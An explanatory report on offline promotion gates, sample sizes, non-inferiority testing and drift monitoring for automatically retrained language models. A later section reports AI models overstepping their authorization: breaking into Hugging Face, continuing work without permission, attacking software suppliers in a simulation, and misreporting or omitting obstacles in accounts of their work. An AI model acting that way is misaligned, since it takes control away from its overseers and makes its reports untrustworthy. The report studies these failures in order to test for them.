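# Offline evaluation gates and online drift monitoring for automatically retrained language models

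## How an automated retraining loop works and where it is checked

A language model is a program that writes text from patterns it picked up in training. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which normally stay fixed once a company puts the model into service, even as its products, policies and customers change. Some companies therefore retrain their models at intervals, often on records of how people used the previous version. They leave most of the work to software, which collects the records, trains a new version, tests it and puts it into service if the results are good enough. Engineers call this continuous training.

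The usual argument for automated retraining is that an unchanged model loses accuracy as the world changes. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a customer-support system at Airbnb, cites a benchmark of daily news questions on which static models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy within a few years, even when they could look up documents. But a new version can also be worse than the old one, and in an automated loop it may reach customers before any engineer has looked at it closely. Companies check for this in two places. Before release, an automated rule called a promotion gate releases or blocks the new version according to its test scores. After release, monitors measure live traffic and raise an alarm when a measurement moves too far.

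### A support assistant with a weekly cycle

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances online. Its customers ask a support assistant questions such as how to return a kettle or whether the warranty covers a cracked lid. For each question, search software finds the relevant help articles and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week. The company retrains the model every week and tests each new version on 1,000 questions.

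The version now serving customers is the incumbent, and the newly trained version is the candidate. The 1,000 questions are the held-out set, which engineers keep out of training. A model trained on them could memorize the answers and still fail on new questions.

### One cycle, from log to release

The cycle starts with logging. The company stores each question, the articles the search returned, the answer, and what the customer did next, such as clicking a thumbs-down or asking for a human. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes such a log at the chip company NVIDIA, whose internal assistant records the user's original question, any reworded version of it, and the reasons users give for their feedback. The feedback is incomplete evidence, because a customer who leaves without complaint may have received the right answer or given up.

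A hundred thousand conversations are too many to check by hand, so the next step selects and scores a portion of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filters the traffic for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and opening turns make up at least 10%. Human annotators rank alternative replies, and Meta trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings by scoring replies. For each selected conversation, Meta generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold. At Airbnb, support staff do the first round of scoring while they handle real cases. They compare two draft replies, record whether they would use one, and mark which help documents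 were relevant. A language model then filters the results. In one comparison, it discarded 34.5% of the examples meant for the model that writes the replies.

These selection rules affect the candidate model's performance. When Airbnb trained only on replies that staff had clearly preferred, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness, the overlap between the sources the model cited and those a human cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, citation correctness was 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718.

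The company then trains the candidate, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing model on the selected examples rather than training a new one from scratch. Meta began its fine-tuning from the same published model, Llama 3.1. Airbnb found it better to continue from its own previous version with a mixture of old and new examples. The share of relevant documents among the top eight search results was 8% higher on historical data and 4% higher on recent data than after training on new examples alone. With this approach, each candidate inherits its predecessor's weights, including any faults in them.

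At the gate, the candidate and the incumbent answer the same 1,000 held-out questions. Reading 2,000 free-text answers a week takes a long time, so the company may use a grader, a model that scores another model's answers in place of a human. Suppose the incumbent gets 900 right. A strict gate would release the candidate only if it got more than 900 right. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, an engineering guide that applies mainly to predictive models, recommends a rule of this kind. A company that retrains to keep up with new products may not expect a better score on old questions, and may accept a small loss. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that the gate allows. If the margin is two percentage points and the scores are treated as exact, a candidate with 880 right answers passes.

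A thousand questions are only a sample, though, so the score depends partly on which questions are drawn. Even if a candidate is three points worse than the incumbent across everything customers ask, a test of 1,000 questions may miss the loss. The test's power is the probability that it detects a loss of that size.

The average can also fall only slightly when the model gets much worse at one type of question. Say 50 of the 1,000 questions concern warranties, and the number of right answers among them drops from 45 to 30. The total falls by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin, but the assistant now gets 40% of warranty questions wrong. Google Cloud therefore advises teams to compare results by segment as well. A subgroup that a team scores separately is called a slice. Small declines within the margin can also add up when the company applies it every week. If ten candidates in a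 row are each half a point worse than the one before, all ten may pass, and the last is five points worse than the model the company started with. The medical literature calls this cumulative decline bio-creep.

A company can test a candidate that passes on live traffic before releasing it to every customer. In a shadow run, the company sends the candidate copies of live requests but doesn't show customers its answers. In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of customers first; at 2% of traffic, that is about 2,000 conversations a week. Meta runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or the current version. Each version typically gets 10% of traffic, and Meta reads the results after a week.

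Once the candidate serves all users, it becomes the incumbent, and the monitors compare current traffic with a reference window, a past period treated as normal, such as the previous four weeks. Conversations with the new version are logged and supply the next round of training examples. A habit the model acquired this week can therefore enter next week's training data, even if the company starts each round from the same published model.

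### The model, the traffic and the surrounding system

When answers get worse, the cause is often something other than the newly trained weights. One possibility is input drift, a change in what users ask or in the documents supplied to the system. For example, the company might launch a coffee machine, and questions about descaling might go from none to 5% of conversations. Another is concept drift, a change in the right answer to the same question, as when the company shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. Concept drift also affects the gate, which will mark the old answer as right until someone corrects the held-out set. Google Cloud uses "concept drift" for shifts in the distribution of inputs, whereas *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, as this report does.

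The third possibility is the system around the model, which includes the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every question), the retrieval software that fetches articles, and the software that serves the model to users. If the search index fails to load this month's new articles, the assistant will give outdated answers even though its weights are the same ones that passed the gate. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that changes to a model, a prompt or retrieval can shift failure rates with no obvious change in the code. Such changes are frequent. In a survey presented in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), 70% of respondents updated their prompts at least monthly and 31% had no structured way of managing them.

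Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and divided a deployed system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the output. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. A team that monitors only the model's output can see that answers have changed without knowing where the fault began.

### Known questions before release, unknown answers after it

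A gate tests the model on questions for which the company already has trusted answers. Most of the customer traffic that a monitor tracks has no labels, which are trusted judgments, usually made by people, of whether an answer was right. If the company's staff check 500 conversations a week, they label 0.5% of the traffic.

For the rest, monitors rely on quantities that software can compute without labels. These include the mix of topics, the refusal rate (the share of requests that the system declines to answer), and groundedness, the extent to which the source text given to the system supports an answer's claims. Measuring groundedness again requires a grader. Each of these quantities can change while answers remain correct, or stay the same while answers become wrong. For example, if an assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a kettle because the help article says so, its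 answer is fully grounded, but it is wrong if the company changed the rule yesterday without updating the article. Naveed and colleagues note more generally that shifts in a model's outputs are visible without labels but do not by themselves establish a loss of performance. Only two of their 94 sources included concept drift among the monitored properties, which may be partly because it is hard to detect without labels.

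The gate can mislead because its questions and scores only approximate real use. Meta met this problem with the twelfth version of its chat model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. But in the live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. The same offline comparison on internal prompts had given only 43.7%, and Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures, or an unusually high score, as a warning sign. The live test was also limited, because higher engagement doesn't mean the replies are correct. For example, a support assistant could keep customers talking longer by failing to solve their problems.

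### Schedules, alarms and near-continuous training

The invented company retrains on a schedule, say every Monday, so its costs are predictable and its staff know when to expect a new version. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, an explainer from a data-platform vendor, suggests choosing the interval by training a model on data from an earlier period, testing it on successive later periods, and measuring how long its performance takes to fall below the acceptable level. If that takes about six weeks, there is a case for retraining monthly.

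An alarm can also start retraining. If a monitor detects that descaling questions have multiplied, or staff find that more answers are wrong, the software begins a training run ahead of schedule. Snowflake insists that the trigger should only start training and that the gate should decide whether the new model replaces the current one, a separation that is easy to lose in an automated system. An input alarm shows that conditions have changed, but not that the model has become worse, and retraining will not repair a broken search index. According to Snowflake, many teams combine a regular schedule with a few such triggers.

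In near-continuous training, a company updates a model's weights from users' reactions within hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding-software company Cursor can release a version as often as every five hours. A cycle this short still produces separate versions that a gate can test. Online learning updates the model as each new observation arrives, so there may be no finished candidate to hold back. Speed limits the choice of checks in both cases, since a week-long live test like Meta's cannot finish before the next update.

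It is hard to say how many language-model teams do any of this, but fine-tuning of some kind is a minority practice in the available surveys. In 2025, 41% of respondents to a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners fine-tuned models, as did 29% in the 2025–2026 survey by DataTalks.Club, a community of data practitioners. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems in production or pilot use. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with unchanged weights, five fine-tuned on examples (three of them only for some clients), and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal guides the updates. Teams said that tuning takes considerable work and that they must repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. The sample drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and on the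 Americas, so its proportions are a rough guide.

Newer figures are consistent with this picture but not conclusive. In the 2026 Amplify survey, 94% of respondents used closed models, whose weights the provider keeps (AI Engineer, 2026). Slides from the survey show that 10% named support for fine-tuning or customization among their top three considerations when choosing a model (AI Engineer, 2026).

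None of these percentages measures automated retraining on live traffic. More than half of Amplify's 2025 respondents update their models at least monthly, and 17% do so weekly, but Amplify discusses those figures in connection with the stream of newly released models, so many of the updates are probably replacements of one supplier's model by another. A few company reports are the only public evidence of how language-model teams divide between scheduled, alarm-triggered and near-continuous training. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Airbnb cut its update cycle from three months to weeks and lists its frequency as weekly, based on a short pilot with 40 support staff and just over 5,000 cases. There is even less evidence on alarm-triggered retraining. Naveed and colleagues found automated retraining more prominent in the literature on older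 kinds of machine learning than in the literature on generative models.

A team that changes its model may not have a gate. Pan and colleagues report that 75% of the teams they studied relied on A/B tests or expert feedback instead of formal benchmarks.

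## How a promotion gate decides, and how small a loss it can see

TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's open-source toolkit for machine-learning pipelines, includes a ready-made automated gate called the Evaluator. It compares a candidate with an earlier model and sends a yes or no to the release step. The toolkit's examples use models that predict a category, but a language-model team can apply the same simple rules to the share of questions each model answers correctly. How reliable a pass is depends mainly on how many questions the team tests and how the rule treats a result that could be due to chance.

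### Threshold rules in TensorFlow and MLflow

TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains that the Evaluator runs the candidate and a baseline on the same test examples. The baseline is usually the last model that passed, which TensorFlow calls the latest "blessed" model. Developers set a value threshold, which is a fixed minimum, and a change threshold, which limits how far the candidate may fall below the baseline. The sample configuration requires an accuracy of at least 0.5 and a change no lower than minus one ten-billionth, so a candidate that ties with the baseline passes, but one more wrong answer would make it fail. A company willing to accept a two-point drop in accuracy would set the change threshold to −0.02 instead.

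Developers can also specify slices of the data. The sample configuration divides the examples by the hour a trip began, and both thresholds apply to each hour's examples as well as to the whole set.

A tutorial from TensorFlow (2021) sets up the gate differently. Its model identifies a penguin's species from four body measurements. The Evaluator computes accuracy for each species, but the thresholds (a minimum of 0.6 and the same near-zero change) apply only to overall accuracy. A candidate that gets worse at recognizing one species can therefore pass if it improves on another, and people will see the decline only if they open the report. The Evaluator then writes a file named BLESSED or NOT_BLESSED, and the next component, the Pusher, copies the model to the serving directory only if the file is named BLESSED.

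On the first run there is no earlier model, so the Evaluator ignores the change threshold. In the penguin example, a first model with 60% accuracy would go into service and become the baseline for the next one. The pipeline looks up the baseline in its database of past runs, so the Evaluator also ignores the threshold on the first run after a team moves to a new, empty database. The baseline is the latest blessed model, which may not be the incumbent. If engineers withdraw a bad version by hand but leave its blessing in the database, the pipeline will compare the next candidate with that bad version.

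MLflow, another open-source toolkit, has a similar check with three possible rules for each metric: a fixed threshold, a minimum absolute gain over the baseline and a minimum relative gain. The example in its documentation requires an accuracy of at least 0.8, an absolute gain of at least 0.05 and a relative gain of at least 5%. To replace an incumbent with 900 right answers out of 1,000, a candidate would need 950. An incumbent above 95% could never be replaced under these settings, because a candidate would have to score more than 100%.

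MLflow requires the absolute gain to be positive and doesn't allow a negative relative gain, so a team can't set either rule to tolerate a loss. If a team has required a gain and there is no baseline score, the candidate fails, which is the opposite of what happens in TensorFlow. The check has no setting for slices, so a team that wanted to protect warranty questions would have to define accuracy on those questions as a separate metric.

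### How far a score can move by chance

In the configurations above, both tools compare scores as if they were exact. A candidate with 899 correct answers fails TensorFlow's near-zero change threshold against an incumbent with 900, although a different sample of questions could easily have put the candidate ahead.

The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. If a model answers a share p of n randomly drawn questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 points. Because of the square root, halving the interval requires four times as many questions.

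This calculation assumes the questions are independent draws from what customers ask. Ten rewordings of the same question about returning a kettle provide little more information than one. The interval also leaves out errors that more questions cannot remove, such as those caused by using a held-out set that is six months old.

Training also adds some randomness. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, a second run with the same data and configuration can produce a slightly different model, and that difference alone can lead to a NOT_BLESSED result.

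### Testing both models on the same questions

A gate's decision is based on the difference between two models' scores. To measure it, a company can test each model on its own random set of questions, or give both models the same set and compare their answers question by question. The second method, called a paired comparison, needs far fewer questions.

On most questions, the two models will both be right or both be wrong. The difference in their scores comes only from the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose these make up 6% of the questions and the candidate scores one percentage point lower than the incumbent. Then only the incumbent is right on 3.5% of all questions, and only the candidate is right on 2.5%.

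To find the number of questions it needs, the company can give each question a value of 1 if the candidate lost it, −1 if the candidate gained it and 0 if the models agreed. The average of these values is the loss, 0.01. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 0.06 − 0.0001 = 0.0599. The standard error of the measured loss for n questions is therefore √(0.0599/n).

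The gate blocks a candidate when its measured loss is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. An equally good candidate will cross that line by chance 5% of the time, which is what a one-sided 5% test means. For a candidate with a real loss to cross it 80% of the time, the real loss has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the line. One point must then equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

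n = 2.487² × 0.0599 / 0.01² ≈ 3,700 questions.

With separate question sets, the chance variation in both scores adds up. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 for the incumbent and 0.89 × 0.11 for the candidate, or 0.1879 in total, and the same formula gives

n = 2.487² × 0.1879 / 0.01² ≈ 11,600 questions for each model.

The company would need to prepare trusted answers for about 23,200 questions instead of 3,700. The table shows the smallest loss each design detects with 80% power under the same assumptions.

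| Questions per model | Same questions for both models | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 3,700 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |
| 11,600 | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |

The 6% disagreement rate is an assumption, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on it. If the models disagreed on 12% of questions, the paired test would need about 7,400. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 18.8% of questions, and the paired test would need 11,600, as many as the unpaired test. A candidate that shares its starting weights and most of its training examples with the incumbent will usually make many of the same mistakes. A team can measure the actual disagreement rate from its previous gate runs.

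*From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht's account of model testing at Airbnb, reports that more than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical, character for character. A grader can score identical answers differently, which a correct scoring method would not do. The same grader's scores also drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences Airbnb was looking for were 1% to 3%. If a company compares this week's candidate with the incumbent's score from last week, the drift may look like a loss. Adding more questions won't help if all the scores have shifted.

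Airbnb stored each score and reused it whenever the same answer to the same example came up again under the same grader settings, so that answer always got the same score. This makes the comparison repeatable, although a stored score may still be wrong. Saberidokht also warns against relying on a significance test alone, and would not release a model because of a difference that reverses when another grader scores the answers.

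### Proving that a loss is small

Suppose the appliance company tests a candidate on only 200 questions and it gets four fewer right than the incumbent. With 6% disagreement, chance alone would produce a loss at least this large about one time in eight, so an analyst would report "no significant difference". But the 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 5.4, so the test was too small to show whether the models are equally good.

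A gate that blocks only statistically significant losses becomes more lenient as the test shrinks, so a team under pressure to ship could get more candidates through by using fewer questions. With 200 questions, the gate would release about two in three candidates that are really two points worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the candidate's loss is at least as large as the margin unless the data make that implausible. Clinical researchers use the same design to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The company calculates the upper limit of the loss, which is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors, and releases the candidate only if this limit is below the margin.

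On 1,000 paired questions with 6% disagreement, 1.645 standard errors are about 1.3 points. With a two-point margin, the measured loss must be below about 0.7 points, so the candidate can answer at most seven fewer questions correctly than the incumbent. If the incumbent answers 900 correctly, the candidate needs at least 893. The simpler rule in the earlier example, which treated the scores as exact, would have passed a candidate with 880.

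The table gives the approximate chance that four rules would release a candidate after one test of this size.

| Rule | Equally good | 1 point worse | 2 points worse | 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fewer right answers than the incumbent | 53% | 11% | under 1% | under 1% |
| At most 20 fewer (two-point margin, scores treated as exact) | over 99% | 91% | 53% | 11% |
| Block only a significant loss (13 or more fewer) | 95% | 63% | 17% | 1% |
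| Non-inferiority with a two-point margin (at most 7 fewer) | 83% | 37% | 5% | under 1% |

The strict rule, which is roughly TensorFlow's sample setting, blocks almost half of all equally good candidates. The second rule has about a 50% chance of releasing a candidate right at the limit of what the company will accept. The non-inferiority rule reduces that chance to 5%, but it blocks one equally good candidate in six and most of those that are one point worse, even though a one-point loss is within the margin. A larger test, with 4,000 questions, would let the same rule release nearly every equally good candidate and 83% of those one point worse, while still releasing only 5% of those two points worse.

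The margin largely determines how many questions the test needs. For an equally good candidate to have an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 930 questions with a two-point margin, 3,700 with a one-point margin and 14,800 with a half-point margin. It is better to base the margin on the harm the loss would do than on the size of the existing test set. With 100,000 conversations a week and one question in each, a two-point loss means 2,000 more wrong answers a week. The company should also set the margin before it sees the scores, because afterwards it can widen the margin to let the candidate pass.

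A candidate can pass this test and still be demonstrably worse. If it scored one point lower on 10,000 questions, the upper limit of its loss would be 1.4 points, well within a two-point margin, but the loss would be far too large to be explained by chance. The company has decided to tolerate a loss of that size, which may be reasonable for one update, though such losses can accumulate over many.

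Neither TensorFlow's sample rules nor MLflow's built-in rules perform this test. A team would have to calculate the confidence limit itself and pass it to the gate instead of the raw score.

### What an average hides, and what slices cost

The warranty questions in the earlier example made up 5% of the test, and an even larger drop can go unnoticed in a smaller group. If 2% of customers write in Spanish, a random test of 1,000 questions contains 20 in Spanish. A drop from 18 right answers to 12 is a fall of 30 points for Spanish speakers, but it lowers the total by only six answers, or 0.6 points. Even the non-inferiority rule with its limit of seven would pass the candidate if nothing else had changed.

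A separate rule for the Spanish slice would probably catch a collapse of this size. If the candidate has a 30% chance of losing each question and gains none, a one-sided 5% test on 20 questions detects the fall about three times in four. The same test would detect a ten-point fall, which is a loss of two questions on average, only about one time in 25.

To detect a ten-point fall with 80% power, the company needs about 80 Spanish questions, if the candidate loses 12% of them and gains 2%. A random sample would need 4,000 questions to include that many. The company can keep the test smaller by adding Spanish questions on purpose and giving each one less weight in the overall average, so that Spanish still counts for 2% of the total. Saberidokht describes a similar mixture at Airbnb, where tests of the full production system combine questions sampled in proportion to traffic with extra examples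 from less common languages and input types.

Each extra slice also adds a chance of blocking a good candidate. If a gate tests 20 slices at the 5% level and the candidate is as good as the current model on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With three metrics for each slice there are 60 tests, and the chance rises to 95%. These figures assume independent results. Metrics computed on the same answers tend to be correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be high enough to stop releases most weeks.

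The usual correction is to make each test stricter. With 20 tests, the company can require significance at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false block at or below 5%. But each slice then needs about 2.2 times as many questions to detect the same loss.

Non-inferiority rules are even harder to pass in this setting. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent slices, it has only about a 1% chance of passing on all of them. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about two and a half times as many questions per slice. A gate that requires proof of no serious loss for every product and language will block nearly every candidate unless the test is very large.

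False blocks delay releases. Engineers who expect false blocks may also start to override the gate, or may retrain with different random seeds until a candidate passes, which gives a bad candidate repeated chances to get through.

A company has to choose which slices can stop a release. It might let the total score and a few slices where mistakes are serious, such as refunds and electrical safety, block a release, and send the other results to a person. Airbnb divides the work in a comparable way when it releases small corrective patches to a model, each trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor. According to Saberidokht, a patch must cause no regression in subject areas that experts have reviewed, and people check the outputs the system is least certain about.

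### Faults that a gate catches well

The sample sizes above apply to small losses spread over many questions. Many real faults are more concentrated. If the new training examples contain the wrong warranty period for kettles, the candidate may get every question on that subject wrong. Ten answers that all change from right to wrong are strong evidence of a fault, even in a small test, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the wrong way only once in 1,024 times.

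Broken formats are even easier to detect. If the assistant has to write order numbers in a form that the returns software can read, a short program can check every answer without labels or a grader. If the candidate gets the format wrong in 1% of answers, a test of 1,000 questions is almost certain to include at least one failure. If the failure rate is 0.1%, the test has a 37% chance of missing the fault.

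Teams can also turn a known failure into a permanent test. Airbnb adds examples from past incidents to the set it runs on every candidate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and the model GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

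A test with no failures also has a margin of error. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so seeing no failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Detecting rare misbehavior takes much larger tests. OpenAI ran a simulation for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding tool Codex, and the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

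A good result on one test of a behavior may not carry over to another. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This reverses the two models' order on the other test, though both tests concern a model that oversteps its authority. Tests can miss ordinary quality losses in the same way. For example, a change to the prompt of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, reduced its quality but passed the company's tests.

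### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to one of the most capable models in use, after the update fell short in testing before release. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

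During the tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how large the losses were or how many trials they were based on.

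Mint reports that the new model also showed less "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. If the company had combined persistence and restraint in a single score, the gain in one could have hidden the loss in the other, just as a good overall average can hide a failing slice.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a new version of OpenAI's flagship model, and people, rather than an automated retraining gate, decided what the results meant. The case shows that tests before release can find a regression serious enough to stop a launch, but it is little evidence of how often an unattended rule would do so.

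OpenAI also used judgment in its next decision. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after dropping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. According to the card, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI accepted the regression this time, but an automated gate that applied TensorFlow's near-zero change threshold to that evaluation would have blocked the release.

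## How updates that each pass can add up to a large loss

Suppose the appliance company's gate allows a loss of up to one percentage point against the incumbent, and every weekly candidate is 0.2 points worse than the version it replaces. Each candidate is well within the margin. If the company releases all 52, an assistant that began the year answering 90% of questions correctly will end it at 79.6%, a loss of 10.4 points.

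Adding questions to the test doesn't solve this problem. At the 6% disagreement rate assumed earlier, the company would need about 93,000 questions to detect a 0.2-point loss with 80% power. A larger test can even speed up the decline if it is a non-inferiority test, which releases a candidate when the results show that its loss is under one point. More questions make that easier to show for a candidate that loses only 0.2 points. With 3,700 questions, the test would release about 63% of these candidates, for an expected fall of 6.6 points over the year. With 10,000, it would release about 95%, and the expected fall would be 9.9 points.

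Bad candidates can also pass by luck. If all 52 candidates were unacceptable and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one bad release would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Few companies would produce 52 bad candidates in a row, but with only five, the chance would still be about 23%.

### Which earlier model to compare with

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied both problems by simulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers of medical AI software get advance approval for a procedure for changing it, instead of returning to the agency for each change. The FDA had not specified what rule the procedure should use to accept or reject an update.

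The simulated software decides whether a patient has a condition. Its sensitivity is the share of affected patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of unaffected patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues compared policies that tested a candidate against the last approved model, the first model, or every model approved so far. The policies that used every approved model, called BAC and BABR, also limited the rate of wrong approvals over time. For comparison, the simulations included a policy that approved everything and one that never updated the model.

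In the first simulation, each candidate lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Every candidate was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two updates both measures were 0.0125 lower. The simulation ran 50 times, for 200 periods each time.

In the second simulation, the candidates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of getting worse and ten of getting better. This is closer to what a well-meaning manufacturer might submit. The table shows the results, with specificity before sensitivity. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved model. The counts are averages for the worst window of 15 periods.

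| Policy | Declining candidates: final performance | Declining candidates: bad approvals | Alternating candidates: average performance | Alternating candidates: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with last approved model | 0.719, 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.790, 0.791 | 0.02 |
| Compare with first model | 0.778, 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.765, 0.766 | 6.30 |
| Compare with all approved models (BAC) | 0.781, 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.786, 0.787 | 0.00 |
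| Compare with all approved models (BABR) | 0.782, 0.777 | 0.00 | 0.786, 0.787 | 0.00 |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 0.762, 0.762 | 15.00 |
| Never update | 0.787, 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697, 0.697 | 0.00 |

When successive candidates got worse, comparing each one with the last approved model let through about nine updates, and scores fell by roughly seven points on each measure. When candidates were compared with the first model instead, scores fell by about one point, because the test measured the accumulated loss and soon blocked further decline.

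The ranking reversed when candidates alternated. The first model was weak, with both measures at about 0.70, so after the early improvements a candidate could lose much of the gains and still look better than the first model. The policy that compared candidates with the first model approved about 42 updates and had the lowest average performance of the policies that tested candidates. The policy that compared them with the last approved model had the highest average, slightly ahead of BAC and BABR, which required stronger evidence before each approval.

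A company that compares each candidate only with the incumbent, roughly as TensorFlow's Evaluator does with the latest blessed model, can miss small losses that add up over many updates. If it compares candidates only with last year's model, it can lose everything it has gained since then without failing the comparison. It can guard against both problems by keeping the weights of several older versions and running them on the same held-out questions as the candidate, which takes more computing but no new labels.

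### Budgeting the chance of a wrong approval

BAC, short for bad approval count, limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to 0.2. It treats this number as a budget and spends part of it on each candidate:

1. When a candidate arrives, BAC sets aside a share of the budget for it. If 15 candidates split 0.2 equally, each gets about 0.013, and an unacceptable candidate has at most a 1.3% chance of approval.
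2. BAC tests the candidate against the approved models in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a candidate must first pass against the oldest model to which it is truly unacceptable. It has at most a 1.3% chance of doing so, so the other comparisons don't need shares of their own.
3. If the evidence is still too weak, BAC can test the candidate again as more patient data come in, for up to five periods in the simulations above. The 1.3% covers all of these attempts together.
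4. When the candidate's tests drop out of the 15-period window, its share goes back into the budget.

The expected number of bad approvals can't be larger than the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 0.2.

BABR gives a manufacturer a larger budget for bad approvals when its models demonstrably improve. It designates an approved model as a new benchmark if the model is demonstrably better than the previous one. It then limits the number of bad approvals relative to one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window, so a single new benchmark doubles the budget from 0.2 to 0.4. Feng and colleagues based the budget on benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equivalent models.

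The main drawback of stricter tests is delay. When the simulated manufacturer kept retraining on a growing dataset, average specificity was 0.858 under BAC and BABR and 0.879 under comparison with the last approved model. All three finished at about 0.955. When every candidate was four points better than the approved model, the averages were 0.753 for BAC, 0.757 for BABR and 0.770 for comparison with the last approved model. The study's text reports a 4% difference in final performance between BABR and comparison with the last approved model, but its results table lists a final value of 0.802 for both.

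The appliance company could limit the chance of any bad release in a year to 5% by testing each of 52 candidates at a significance level of about 0.1%. With a one-point margin, it would then need about 9,300 questions instead of 3,700 to give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. The 5% limit only covers candidates whose loss is at least the margin, so the company would still need to compare candidates with older models to stop the 0.2-point losses from adding up.

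A budget of this kind can't last forever without making updates harder to approve. If BAC's window had no end, used shares would never return, and each new candidate would have to pass with a smaller share. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this conflict, in which a self-improving system can't both keep the total risk of unsafe changes finite and accept improvements indefinitely if the risk allowed for each change shrinks as a power of the number of changes. Feng and colleagues suggest, as a practical compromise, that human experts conduct a full review every couple of years and an automated policy handle the updates in between.

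BAC and BABR also assume that the patients and the data source stay roughly the same. In a simulation where some bad candidates looked better at certain times, BAC had an average specificity of 0.687, lower than the 0.711 achieved by never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses approval when the population changes.

### Error budgets for language-model agents

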